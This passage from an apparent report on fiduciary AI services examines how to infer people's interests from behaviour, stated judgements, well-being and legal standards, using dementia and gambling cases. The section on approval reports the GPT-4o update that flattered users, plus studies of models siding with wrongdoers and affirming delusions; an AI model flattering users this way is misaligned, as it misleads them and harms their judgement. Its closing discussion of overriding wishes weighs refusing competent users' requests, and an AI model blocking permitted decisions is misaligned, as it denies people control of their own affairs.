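Armstrong and Mindermann also suggest that it may help to look at how a person reaches a decision. Their example is Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, we could read the code and see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean, and a human brain has no such labels.

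### What the main repairs assume

Researchers have proposed several ways to infer rewards from the behaviour of people who don't choose perfectly. Each gets past the theorem by making an assumption that behaviour can't confirm, so the best test of a method is whether its assumption is likely to hold for the person in question.

Evans and colleagues write known biases into the planner. Their simulated people may have false beliefs and may be present-biased, and only some foresee their own weakness. One sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Another takes a longer route to avoid passing the shop. Neither route makes much sense for someone who simply wants the nearest doughnut or the quickest way to the café. The program searches for the combination of preferences, beliefs and biases that best explains what each person does.

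In another example, a person eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once. A model without present bias infers that she prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because her two visits to the doughnut shop look like lapses. This is an improvement in principle, since the model can infer that a person doesn't want what she most often chooses. But 0.59 isn't much better than a coin toss, and the model reaches it only because present bias is one of the biases it includes.

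The method therefore depends on the list containing the right biases. The program also treats what she would choose without discounting as her real preference, which is a value judgement. Evans and colleagues tested their approach by asking people to explain similar journeys. In one experiment, 120 people gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the traveller gave in to temptation or avoided it. The program's inferences about lapses are therefore much like those of onlookers, but the experiment can't show that the onlookers are right.

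A program of this kind could at least consider whether the man who pays every caller does so out of generosity or because he has false beliefs about who is calling or whether he has already paid. Both would explain the payments equally well, so the program's answer would depend on how likely the programmer thought each one was before seeing the record of payments.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples for which the true reward is already known. They therefore don't have to list biases. The network can learn that a certain kind of fumbling means somebody wants the cup, without a theory of why people fumble. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards even from very poor demonstrations, about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. Given enough data, the method does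 as well as any method could with the same evidence.

This approach relies on two assumptions: somebody must know the true rewards in the training examples, and the people the system later serves must behave like the people it learned from. Researchers could partly meet both by giving people with mild dementia tasks with a set goal, such as paying the gas bill and making no other payments, and recording their mistakes. A system would learn something useful from these records. But a man who follows a researcher's instructions for an hour may behave differently when he is handling his own money and a persuasive caller is on the phone, and in two years he will probably make different mistakes.

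Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that a wrong planner, or model of behaviour, almost always leads to a wrong reward. They also cite a result showing that when actions vary continuously, as in steering a car, a tiny error in the model can produce an almost unlimited error in the inferred reward.

Some people choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. A new customer of a film service may try several genres before she settles on thrillers. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer, such as the film service, can infer from the choices of someone like her. They begin with a *no-regret* learner, a person whose average loss from choosing badly shrinks towards zero over time. If she faces the same choice repeatedly, the observer can guess that whatever she chose last is best for her. The observer's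 total error is then at most slightly larger than her own.

However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover this learner's full reward function. Her behaviour eventually shows that she likes thrillers best, but it may not show by how much, which an agent often needs to know. If thrillers cost twice as much as comedies, whether a thriller is worth the extra money depends on how much more she likes it. The researchers get a stronger result for a person who makes noisy choices and whose estimates of her own rewards converge on the truth, though the observer must also know how noisy her choices are.

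Both results depend on the person getting better at choosing, but people with dementia usually get worse at it. A service that gave the most weight to the man's most recent choice would be relying on the one he made when he was most ill.

A service can keep all the candidate rewards, rather than look for one correct reward, and choose the action that does least badly under the worst of them. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) takes this approach. For example, if a service knows only that a gambler either plays for fun and can afford it or is ruining himself, it would work out how badly each action could turn out across those two cases and choose the one with the least bad worst result.

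| What the service does | Loss if he can afford it | Loss if he is ruining himself | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases his wages as usual | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Blocks every bet | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Allows a small sum each evening | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The small sum is the robust choice because it is never terrible, even though it is never the best option. Many sensible relatives would probably do the same. Lazzati and Metelli also point out that the worst case may still be too bad to accept, in which case the service needs more evidence or must settle for a weaker guarantee.

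This assumes that the true reward is among the candidates. If the designers had started from a noisy-choice model with a positive *k*, they might have left out the possibility that he is ruining himself. The service would then release his wages and report a worst-case loss of zero. If they had excluded nothing, Armstrong and Mindermann's bound would apply, and the worst-case loss would be at least half the loss from the worst mistake the service could make.

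### What economists assume

Economists have inferred preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, in a field called dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that this field and inverse reinforcement learning arrived at nearly the same mathematics, including the same noisy-choice formula. But the two fields often interpret the formula differently. In the economists' interpretation, a person always chooses what is best for her, and her choices look random only because the observer can't see everything she sees. On this view, the woman who picks A 73% of the time is also choosing what is best for her the other 27%, perhaps because of something the observer didn't see, such as rain.

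On the economists' reading, an agent who always gave her A would be wrong roughly a quarter of the time, but if the 27% are slips, the agent would choose better than she does herself.

Choices also reveal only differences in value. They might show that A is better than B by 1, but not whether both are pleasant or both are awful. Economists usually deal with this by assuming they know the reward for one action in each state, called the *anchor*. One study of people who read serial fiction, for example, set the reward for giving up on a story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this is "far from innocuous". If the anchor is wrong, the model can fit the person's behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong rewards.

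Doing nothing is a popular anchor, meaning the action whose reward is set at zero, and it is probably a fair one for a healthy person. It is a poor choice for someone who does nothing because she can't get up. If she misses lunch as a result, the model would treat missing lunch as the baseline for measuring every other outcome in her life.

Economists often also assume that people's beliefs are accurate. For the gambler, this means he knows the odds. Since he keeps betting at a loss, an economist who makes this assumption must conclude that he enjoys betting enough to make up for the money he loses. That may be true of him, but the economist would conclude the same about a man who was certain he was about to win.

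These assumptions do less harm when the person's situation stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, if the noisy-choice model is right, all the rewards that fit someone's behaviour rank any two policies the same way in the same environment. Their rankings can differ once the environment changes. The woman without a car might use the expensive corner shop because she likes it or because she dislikes walking. Once a service can have groceries delivered, the best choice for her depends on which reward is correct.

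Observing people in more than one environment can help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that if a person follows the noisy-choice model with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments, an observer can recover the reward, up to a constant. If the woman moved next door to a supermarket and still walked to the corner shop, we would know that she liked the shop. The result assumes that only the environment changed, but when a man with dementia moves into a care home, his memory has usually changed as well.

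Inverse reinforcement learning works in some large applications. Rawat and Rust describe a model that Google Maps trained on 110 million trips, which improved its route recommendations by 16% to 24%. Drivers mostly know where they are going and soon find out if a road is slow, so it is reasonable to assume they choose fairly well. But most drivers are not among the people who most need someone to act for them.

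### When more use means less benefit

Companies that run apps often just measure *engagement*, such as how long people stay, and show people whatever increases it. They rarely try to infer a full reward function. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) built a model to see when optimising for engagement goes wrong. They assume that the company sincerely wants to benefit its users, so greed can't explain any failure in the model.

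In the model, a user looks at one item after another, and two selves compete to decide whether she goes on. The reflective self gets a value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a chance *q* that it still wants more. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. The impulsive self simply reacts to the item in front of her. With probability *p* the item hooks it, and she goes on to the next one whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the *moreishness* of the content. On average,

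items per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

benefit per visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first part of each formula covers the items she looks at while the reflective self is still interested, and the second covers those she looks at because she can't stop. The second group adds to her engagement but subtracts from her benefit. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app at all, and stays away if it expects a visit to do more harm than good.

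Suppose that *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and that the company makes its content steadily more moreish.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | She stays away | 0 |

The company sees a user's visits get longer and thinks things are going well, but then she deletes her account. The content that maximises her engagement leaves her with no benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever only the content's moreishness changes.

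If the company had instead made its content interesting for longer, raising *q* to 0.9 and leaving *p* at 0, her visits would also have lasted 10 items, but each visit would have been worth 10 to her. The company can't tell from the length of her visits which of the two changes it has made.

More engagement therefore means less benefit when it comes from moreishness, but more when it comes from content that the reflective self values for longer. Moreishness and value often rise together, because gripping videos also tend to be better ones. Suppose that *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*. Her benefit then grows from 5 to 6 as *p* rises from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that, even though her visits keep getting longer. To stop where her benefit is highest, a company would have to know something besides how long she stayed.

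Kleinberg and colleagues mention a browser plug-in that works for the user by reordering what she sees. It will still make the same mistakes as the company if it has only her behaviour to go on. The model also makes a normative assumption by adopting the reflective self's view of what is good for her. Someone who thinks the impulsive self's pleasure counts for something would see less harm in the longer visits.

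In the model, the user's only protection is that she can stay away. Staying away keeps her benefit from falling below zero and signals to the company that something is wrong. Some people can't stay away. Suppose someone has lost the ability to decide not to open the app, and *p* is 0.9. By the same formulas, each visit lasts 14 items and leaves him worse off by 4, yet the company would count him among its most enthusiastic users. The man who picks up the phone every time it rings is in much the same position.

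### What incapacity does to the record

Some people show no behaviour to learn from. A woman in a coma takes no actions, so a program that starts with a guess about what she wants and updates it on what she does will end with the same guess. The program still gives an answer, and people may mistake it for something learned about her.

Even a long record can lack the choices that matter. Methods based on the noisy-choice model generally need a person to take every action at least sometimes, and the man who pays every caller has never refused one. His share of refusals is zero, so the formula for the gap in value gives no finite answer, and the ledger puts no upper limit on how much he prefers paying. A programmer can set a limit, but the estimate of how much he likes to give then depends on the limit the programmer chose.

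Illness can also change what the behaviour means. Suppose a man used to choose the garden over the television 73% of the time, with *k* = 1 and a gap of 1. As his dementia progresses, he enjoys the garden as much as ever, but he gets confused about which door leads to it, and his *k* falls to 0.25. He now chooses the garden 56% of the time. A service that still assumed *k* = 1 would infer a gap of about 0.25, conclude that he had lost three-quarters of his preference for the garden, and perhaps stop offering to take him there. His choices alone can't show whether he likes the garden less or has become less reliable at choosing what he likes, but a nurse who saw him trying the wrong door would know.

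The service gets the direction right in that example, but it can get it wrong when the impairment, or somebody who exploits it, steadily pushes a person towards the worse option. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the products, and conclude that they like the products. Similarly, the man's ledger partly reflects the callers' skill. If the service assumes a positive *k*, every payment raises the probability it assigns to his wanting to pay, so another year of data would make the mistake worse.

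Behaviour from before the illness, such as the man's December gifts, avoids these problems. But to use the gifts, a service has to assume that what mattered to him then still matters to him, or that it should count even if he no longer cares, which is what people disagree about in Margo's case. The gifts also don't show how much he would give up for the charity. Thirty years of gifts fit a reward function in which he valued the charity above almost any comfort, but also one in which he gave away what he could easily spare. Which one a service uses affects how much it concludes he should give if he now has less to spare.

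Because one person's record is short, a fiduciary AI service will often learn from its other customers as well, and many of them may also be in difficulty. A bank can notice that an eighty-year-old man has made forty transfers to strangers in a month because hardly any of its other customers do that. But a service might treat forty transfers as normal if most of its customers are being pestered by the same callers.

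The people who least resemble the rest of the group would suffer in a different way. The woman with the broken hip, for example, judges her options as well as she ever did. Suppose that most customers choose unreliably, and that the service estimates a single *k* of 0.25 for everyone. If she picks one grocer over another 73% of the time, the service will infer a gap of 4 when the true gap is 1. It might then pay far too much to keep using her favourite. Alternatively, its designers, knowing that most customers choose unreliably, might have told it to give little weight to anyone's choices, in which case it would disregard her good judgment.

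Training the service on the general public would suit the woman with the broken hip better but the man on the telephone worse, since the service would treat him as a healthy and very generous customer. Using different models for different people would avoid this, but only if the service knew who was ill. The early rise in missed payments that Gresenz and colleagues measured is too small to identify any one person, so for several years the man would probably get the model meant for the woman.

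## Other evidence of a person's interests

If a service can't tell the woman with the broken hip from the man on the telephone by their spending, it could ask each of them what they want. Her answer would settle most questions about her interests, but he might say that he is glad to help his nephew.

Benthall and Shekman treat such questions as one stage in a procedure for designing or auditing a fiduciary AI service. The man's bill-paying service can illustrate its six steps:

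1. *Context.* The designers establish what the service is for and which rules apply. This one manages money, so it has no business choosing his medicines.
2. *Identification.* They decide who the principals are. Here it is the man, even if his daughter opened the account.
3. *Assessment.* They find out what is in his best interests.
4. *Aggregation.* If he shared the account with a wife, they would decide how to combine the couple's interests and whose should prevail in a conflict.
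5. *Loyalty.* They check that the service pursues the interests they have assessed.
6. *Care.* They check that it is as well informed and reliable as the context demands.

A mistake in assessing a person's interests spoils the later steps, because a loyal service will then pursue the wrong thing. Benthall and Shekman find it somewhat reassuring that designers need to assess those interests only within the service's role. This limit is less helpful than it sounds, because decisions within the role can depend on other parts of the person's life. The bill-paying service doesn't need information about the man's taste in music, but it can't decide about his December gift without information about whether he will soon need a care home.

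Benthall and Shekman recommend combining behaviour with stated judgements, measurements of well-being and legal standards. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is consistent with any interests, so much of the evidence has to come from the other sources. Benthall and Shekman also advise against letting a service keep learning a person's interests while it runs, because it might learn to manipulate the evidence. This is a drawback for someone with dementia, because an assessment made in March may be out of date by October.

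### Asking people

The usual way to learn from stated judgements is to show people pairs of options, ask which is better, and fit a reward function that predicts their answers. Chatbot developers do this with pairs of responses in *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, then train the chatbot to produce responses that the reward function scores highly.

Researchers can ask people about situations in which nobody could observe a choice. Beshears and colleagues point out that a researcher can ask a diner, four hours before dinner, how many courses she plans to eat, but can observe only what she orders at the restaurant. Answers can also show which choices to distrust. In the US, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit. Investors who chose index funds with low fees were more confident in their choice than those who chose funds with high fees, so an adviser might reasonably give more weight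 to choices people feel sure about. This works only if people have some sense of when they are confused, and the man on the telephone may feel sure of his choice.

People often fail to do what they say they will. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little. A third of these planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and colleagues think a good model of a person should explain both what she says and what she does, though an economist might give little weight to what she says. Their view seems right here, because procrastinators would say they were saving too little, plan to save more, and then put it off.

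Answers also vary with how the question is worded. Benthall and Shekman note that people judge an option differently when someone describes it as a risk of loss instead of a chance of gain. These problems are small for a soldier abroad who can clarify what she meant, or for a gambler who can give a sensible answer on Monday. A man with dementia, however, may be able to say whether he likes his soup but not whether he can afford to give away $500. A woman in a coma can't answer at all, so others must use what she said earlier or a guess from a tool such as a patient preference predictor.

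### Approval and benefit

People's ratings of a service are the easiest judgements to collect, but they can be badly misleading. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' feedback and released the update,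 a decision it later called "the wrong call". Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so the episode is better evidence that users' approval failed as a test of the update than that training on their approval caused the flattery.

Experiments since then have measured what flattery does to people. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports on a study in *Science* led by Myra Cheng and Dan Jurafsky, who tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51% of the time. In one experiment, described in KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026), 800 people discussed a conflict from their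 own lives with either an affirming or a non-affirming AI. Those who talked to the affirming one became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. People also trusted and preferred the affirming AI. A more neutral tone made no difference, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*, so people were responding to what the AI said about their actions.

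Being less willing to apologise isn't always bad for someone, since some people apologise too much. But the researchers had asked participants for conflicts in which they may have been at fault, and a friend who took their side would probably have given many of them bad advice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one assistant. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were told to be agreeable to different degrees, and one had no special instructions. On a test in which a user kept pushing for a different answer, the accuracy-first version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most agreeable version 8.7%. About 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one of the versions or used it to improve their emails. They rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and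 less satisfying than the others, although the final emails were about equally good whichever version had helped. The study doesn't show that accuracy helped these people, because the accuracy scores came from a separate test. It also gives no sign that people reward extra flattery, since they rated the agreeable versions no higher than the one without special instructions.

There is other evidence that people's approval is a more reliable guide to their interests than the GPT-4o episode suggests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human comparisons between chatbot responses. The two responses were most often equally agreeable. The preferred response was the more agreeable one only slightly more often than it was the less agreeable one, by between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points. People often favoured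 agreement most when the user was right. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, agreeable responses had an advantage of 23.4 points in one collection and a disadvantage of 2.3 points in another, so the result depends a good deal on whom the researchers ask and how.

The same researchers found that personalisation had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The profiles described invented people, but the result should worry anyone designing a fiduciary service, because such a service would presumably hold a profile of every customer.

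People with impaired judgement are probably the least able to resist flattery. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models optimised for well-being, describes conversations in which people voiced fear or uncertainty about their delusions and the assistant kept affirming the delusions. Even healthy users are unlikely to notice flattery, according to research cited in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026). Some who do notice it like it anyway. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found users who valued ChatGPT's validation as an accessible form of therapy, and for a lonely person some of that benefit may be real. But users' approval doesn't show that a service is good for them, since the man on the telephone would also approve of one that praised his generosity and paid his callers promptly.

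### Teaching a service deliberately

Most inverse reinforcement learning relies on the behaviour of people who are just going about their lives. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Benthall and Shekman consider promising, an expert deliberately teaches the system its objectives.

Suppose the woman with the broken hip orders the same tea every week. Her receipts don't show what to buy when the tea has sold out. If she were teaching the service, she would show it an order for a week when the tea was unavailable, and another for a week when its price had doubled. The service could learn more from a few well-chosen examples like these than from a year of receipts.

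The teacher has to know the goal and be able to demonstrate it. The father who saves for his daughter's university fees could teach a service what the money is for, but he would also teach it to buy his overpriced fund. An expert could correct the choice of fund but would not know what the money is for, so they need to teach the service together.

A man in the early stages of dementia could teach a service how much he wants to give to charity, if he still had the capacity to decide that. The service would need to keep what he taught it separate from his later behaviour, because a caller could easily coach him to teach it something else. After he lost capacity, his daughter could teach it instead, but it would then learn her view of his interests, which might be influenced by her hopes of an inheritance.

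### Measuring well-being

A service could also try to measure how well someone's life is going. Researchers can survey people about how often they feel good and for how long, and some measures also include facts such as health and employment. Benthall and Shekman think these measures are worth having but noisy, because most of what affects a person's well-being has nothing to do with the service. For example, a client whose marriage is ending may report feeling miserable even though her financial adviser did everything right.

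Small effects on well-being are practically impossible to detect in one person. The experiment that detected a slight benefit from leaving Facebook needed thousands of participants. A company could use well-being surveys to compare two designs across many customers, but it couldn't learn from one customer's answers whether a design was slightly bad for her.

Some measurements of well-being don't need the person to say anything, so they are especially useful when the person has lost capacity. A nurse can count how often the former cellist frets on days with and without music, and the sister of the woman who loves warm water can tell when a room is too loud for her. They can't do this for somebody in a coma. Comfort also doesn't capture everything that may matter, since the man who pays every caller could enjoy the calls and stay in an excellent mood until his money ran out.

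### What a reasonable person would want

Sometimes the law sets a standard, so nobody has to find out what a particular person wants. The *prudent investor rule*, which many US states have adopted, governs how trustees invest. An older version, from an 1830 case, required them to put regular income ahead of speculative gains. Under the modern rule, which follows portfolio theory, trustees judge an investment by its effect on the risk and return of everything the trust holds.

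Take the newborn with an inheritance. His trustee can buy shares in two companies. Each is expected to return 6% a year, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary) of 20%, and their returns are unrelated. If she puts everything into one company, the trust has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%. If she splits the money equally, the expected return is still 6%, but the standard deviation falls to

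√(0.5² × 20² + 0.5² × 20²) ≈ 14%.

Hardly anyone saving for the future would want the extra risk for no extra return, so she can split the money without knowing the baby's tastes. The rule would also have protected the worker who put her whole pension into her employer's stock.

The rule works by ignoring what is unusual about people. Benthall and Shekman give the example of a beneficiary who wants the trustee to sell certain companies' shares for political reasons, which the trustee would not necessarily have a duty to do. Ignoring such views does a newborn no harm, because a newborn has none. But if a woman campaigned against tobacco for forty years and is now in a coma, holding tobacco shares for her might be a betrayal, and her trustee couldn't learn that from the rule alone.

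Benthall and Shekman suggest that courts might one day apply a similar *prudent user rule* to digital services. The addictive social media company they imagine could not then defend itself by pointing to engagement. Such a rule would be easier to defend if it banned bad evidence than if it limited hours of use, because the participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment differed so much in their self-control that any single limit would have been wrong for many of them.

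### Six methods from economics

Beshears and colleagues propose six ways to identify people's normative preferences when their choices are unreliable. Only some of these methods require the person to be capable, a difference that matters a great deal for people who have lost capacity, though little for pension savers.

| Method | How it works | Who must be capable |
|---|---|---|
| Structural estimation | Fit a model of both preferences and mistakes, then decide which parts deserve weight | Nobody in principle, but the model must describe the person's mistakes correctly |
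| Active decisions | Remove the default and make the person choose | The person, now |
| Asymptotic choice | Give most weight to choices made after long experience | The person, while learning |
| Aggregated choices | Average many people's choices so that random errors cancel | The other people |
| Self-reports | Ask the person | The person, when asked |
| Informed preferences | Use the views of experts or of people with training | The experts or trained people |

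New credit card holders pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and each time someone pays a fee, her chance of paying it again the next month drops by a third. She learns from experience, so her later behaviour is better evidence of what she wants. If a person has dementia, his earlier choices are better evidence, and an agent should look for the last ones he made while he was still well.

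Averaging people's choices helps identify their interests only when their errors are random. Many workers hold too much of their employer's stock, so averaging their choices would reproduce the mistake. Training also has limits. A two-page survey that explained the value of an employer's matching contributions did not persuade workers who hadn't joined the pension plan to enrol, so a short leaflet is unlikely to turn a confused choice into an informed one.

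Because every method has weaknesses, Beshears and colleagues think governments should give advice only when the methods tend to agree, and should leave people free to ignore it. The earlier habits of the man on the telephone, before he fell ill, the choices of healthy donors and any expert's advice would all count against paying a stranger who claims to be his nephew. These kinds of evidence would probably conflict over the December gift.

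### Impatience

Benthall and Shekman suggest that a service might learn a person's rewards by assuming one level of patience, then advise her as if she had the same rewards but more patience. The standard model represents patience by a yearly *discount factor* between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of a reward that is a year away.

| Yearly discount factor | Value of 10 now | Value of 15 next year | Better option |
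|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, inferred from her choices | 10 | 9 | Take the 10 |
| 0.9, used for the advice | 10 | 13.5 | Wait for the 15 |

The advice differs from her choice for any factor above two-thirds, which is 10 divided by 15.

Her choices don't reveal the rewards and the discount factor separately. Suppose the service learns that she would swap the later option for anything above 9 today. If her factor is 0.6, that option will be worth 15 to her when it arrives. If her factor is already 0.9, it will be worth only 10, perhaps because she expects to be too ill to enjoy it. A service that wrongly assumed 0.6 would value waiting at 13.5 (0.9 × 15) instead of 9, and would advise her to give up the better option.

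Even if the service has the numbers right, her impatience may not be an error. Someone with present bias plans to wait and then changes her mind, so an adviser can at least appeal to her own plan. This woman has no plan to wait, because even a year in advance she would compare 10 × 0.6 = 6 with 15 × 0.6² = 5.4 and choose the earlier reward. An adviser could correct her if she hadn't noticed how much she would gain by waiting. But if she understands that and still wants the 10, she has no mistaken belief to correct, and the extra patience reflects the preference of whoever designed the service.

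The risk of dying before a reward arrives can also justify impatience. Someone with a 60% chance of living to enjoy the reward would be right to multiply its value by 0.6. A man with a progressive illness might therefore be sensible to take his holiday this summer rather than wait.

Benthall and Shekman cite an argument that a fiduciary may have a duty to be more patient than its principal. If the principal can decide for herself, it is better to show her both calculations and let her choose. If a person has lost capacity, a surrogate has to decide, and should find out whether he was always impatient. If he spent freely all his life, that is some evidence that he valued living that way. If he saved for thirty years and began spending only when he became ill, his impatience is much more likely to be a symptom.

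### The standards of a role

Some researchers think preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from deeper values and reasons, and that preferences change with time, circumstances and other people's influence. They accept that a reward function can work for a narrow task such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade price against quality. But they would align a general assistant with the *normative ideal of a good assistant*, meaning the standards people agree such an assistant should meet, rather than with the user's preferences.

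They suggest that a good assistant admits when it is unsure what a person wants. If she is choosing between two very different careers, it helps her make an informed choice and doesn't pretend to know which is better for her. When a passing request conflicts with her values, it puts her values first, and it won't harm others for her. They add that developers already train chatbots partly in this way, since the people who compare responses usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it.

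This is attractive in the case of the man on the telephone. A good bookkeeper who saw forty transfers to strangers would ask questions before making another, without first having to work out how generous the man is. But the standards don't specify how much he would want to give to his old charity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn the preferences of each person it helps, so the problem of finding evidence of those preferences remains.

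Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues develop the criticism in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), objecting that preferences mix values with addiction, social pressure and passing fads. A woman who puts her career ahead of her relationships has the same preference ranking whether she is ambitious or is giving in to her family's expectations. They propose *thick models of value*, which would record in a structured form what people care about and why. An assistant might then work out that a user who asks about health wants energy and enjoyment rather than the longest possible life. They concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical. It would also depend on people being able to give reasons, which many of those who most need an agent can't do.

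Their complaint about current practice has some support. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in for them. They also worry that developers are replacing human judges with language models, which could make it harder for people to contest the values an AI system learns.

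One experiment suggests that the standards of a role can also go wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, then trained a small model to score well on them. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained on criteria that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, most people would want a good assistant to be supportive, and a crude version of supportiveness brings back the flattery that made approval unreliable.

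Fumagalli and other defenders of informed preferences could reply that a role's standards are justified only because informed people would want them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution, because addiction or oppression may change a person's values without making her less informed. They want everyone affected to negotiate the standards. The woman who loves warm water can't take part in a negotiation, so somebody would have to speak for her there too, using whatever evidence they had of her interests.

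How much each source can offer depends on what the person lacks. "Earlier" means evidence from before the person lost capacity.

| What the person lacks | Stated judgements | Deliberate teaching | Measured well-being | Reasonable-person standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, in infancy | None | Experts only, on general needs | Comfort and distress | Useful |
| Capacity, in a coma | Earlier only | Earlier, or experts on general needs | Almost none | Useful, but may miss her values |
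| Capacity, in dementia | Earlier, plus simple likes now | Earlier, or experts and carers | Comfort and distress | Useful, but may miss his values |
| Expertise | Good on aims | Person on aims, expert on means | Often too late to help | Good on means |
| Time or presence | Good | Good, if she can spare the time | Good, but noisy | Rarely needed |
| Self-control | Best when given in advance | Best when done in advance | Useful over months | Useful against addictive designs |
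| Means of checking the agent | Good on aims, poor on the agent's performance | Good on aims; an independent expert can test the agent | Weak evidence of the agent's performance | Give a benchmark for the agent |

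## Loyalty, overriding a person's wishes, and oversight of the service

Good evidence of a person's interests will sometimes show that what she is asking for is bad for her. Her service must then choose between the obedience model of loyalty, which means doing as she says, and the best-interests model.

### A pension and a bet

Suppose a retired bookkeeper of 63, in good health, tells her AI service to cash in her whole $240,000 pension and buy shares in one small mining company. She thinks the shares have a one-in-five chance of being worth six times what she paid, and will otherwise be worth nothing. If she is right, she would end up with 0.2 × 6 × $240,000 = $288,000 on average, which is more than she started with, but she would have a four-in-five chance of losing the whole pension.

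An obedient service buys the shares, but it still owes her care, so it should first tell her if cashing in the pension will bring a large tax bill. A service that strictly follows the best-interests model would probably refuse, since losing a pension would hurt most people far more than gaining a fortune would help them. But she may own her house, have nobody to support, and have wanted all her life to take one big chance. She already knows whether these things are true, while the service would have to find out before it could judge the bet bad for her.

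A sensible human adviser would tell her that she will probably lose the money, suggest that she risk $40,000 instead, ask her to confirm in two days, and then do as she says. This seems the right way to treat the bookkeeper.

Suppose the same request comes from the man who pays every caller, after a caller told him about the mine. A service that simply obeyed him would send his pension to whoever phoned last. Warning him before complying is hardly better, because he may agree with every warning, forget it by evening and confirm two days later. The service first has to find out whether he can make this decision. It could ask him to explain in his own words what happens if the shares fail and where he heard of the company, then ask again the next day. If he can explain on both days that he will probably lose the money and what he would live on, he may well have capacity, and the service should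 treat him like the bookkeeper. If he can't, it should hold the money and call his daughter.

### Authority over one's own life

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to force him to do something. Part of his argument was that people know their own circumstances far better than those who interfere, who tend to go by their own tastes. Mill also valued choosing for its own sake, and thought that somebody who lets others plan his life needs no ability except imitation. This second argument gives the bookkeeper authority over her pension even if she is wrong about the mine.

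The economist Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, reaches a similar position in *The Community of Advantage* (2018). He objects that economists usually address their advice to an imaginary benevolent ruler who decides what is good for everyone, and he addresses the people themselves instead. He argues that each person has reason to want more opportunities to get whatever she may turn out to want, even if her wants change with her mood. On this view, a service that refuses the bookkeeper is supervising her when neither she nor anyone else asked it to.

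Permission to override people's wishes is also easy to abuse. A company that earns a fee on the money it manages has a motive to conclude that customers who want to withdraw their money aren't thinking clearly.

Even an honest company would mostly stop people who can decide for themselves. Suppose 10,000 customers ask to withdraw their savings, and 200 of them lack the capacity to decide. A screening program flags 90% of those 200 and 5% of the others. It flags 180 people who lack capacity and 490 who have it, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flags have capacity. If the service refused every flagged withdrawal, 490 people would lose control of their money. A phone call and a two-day wait would do most of them very little harm.

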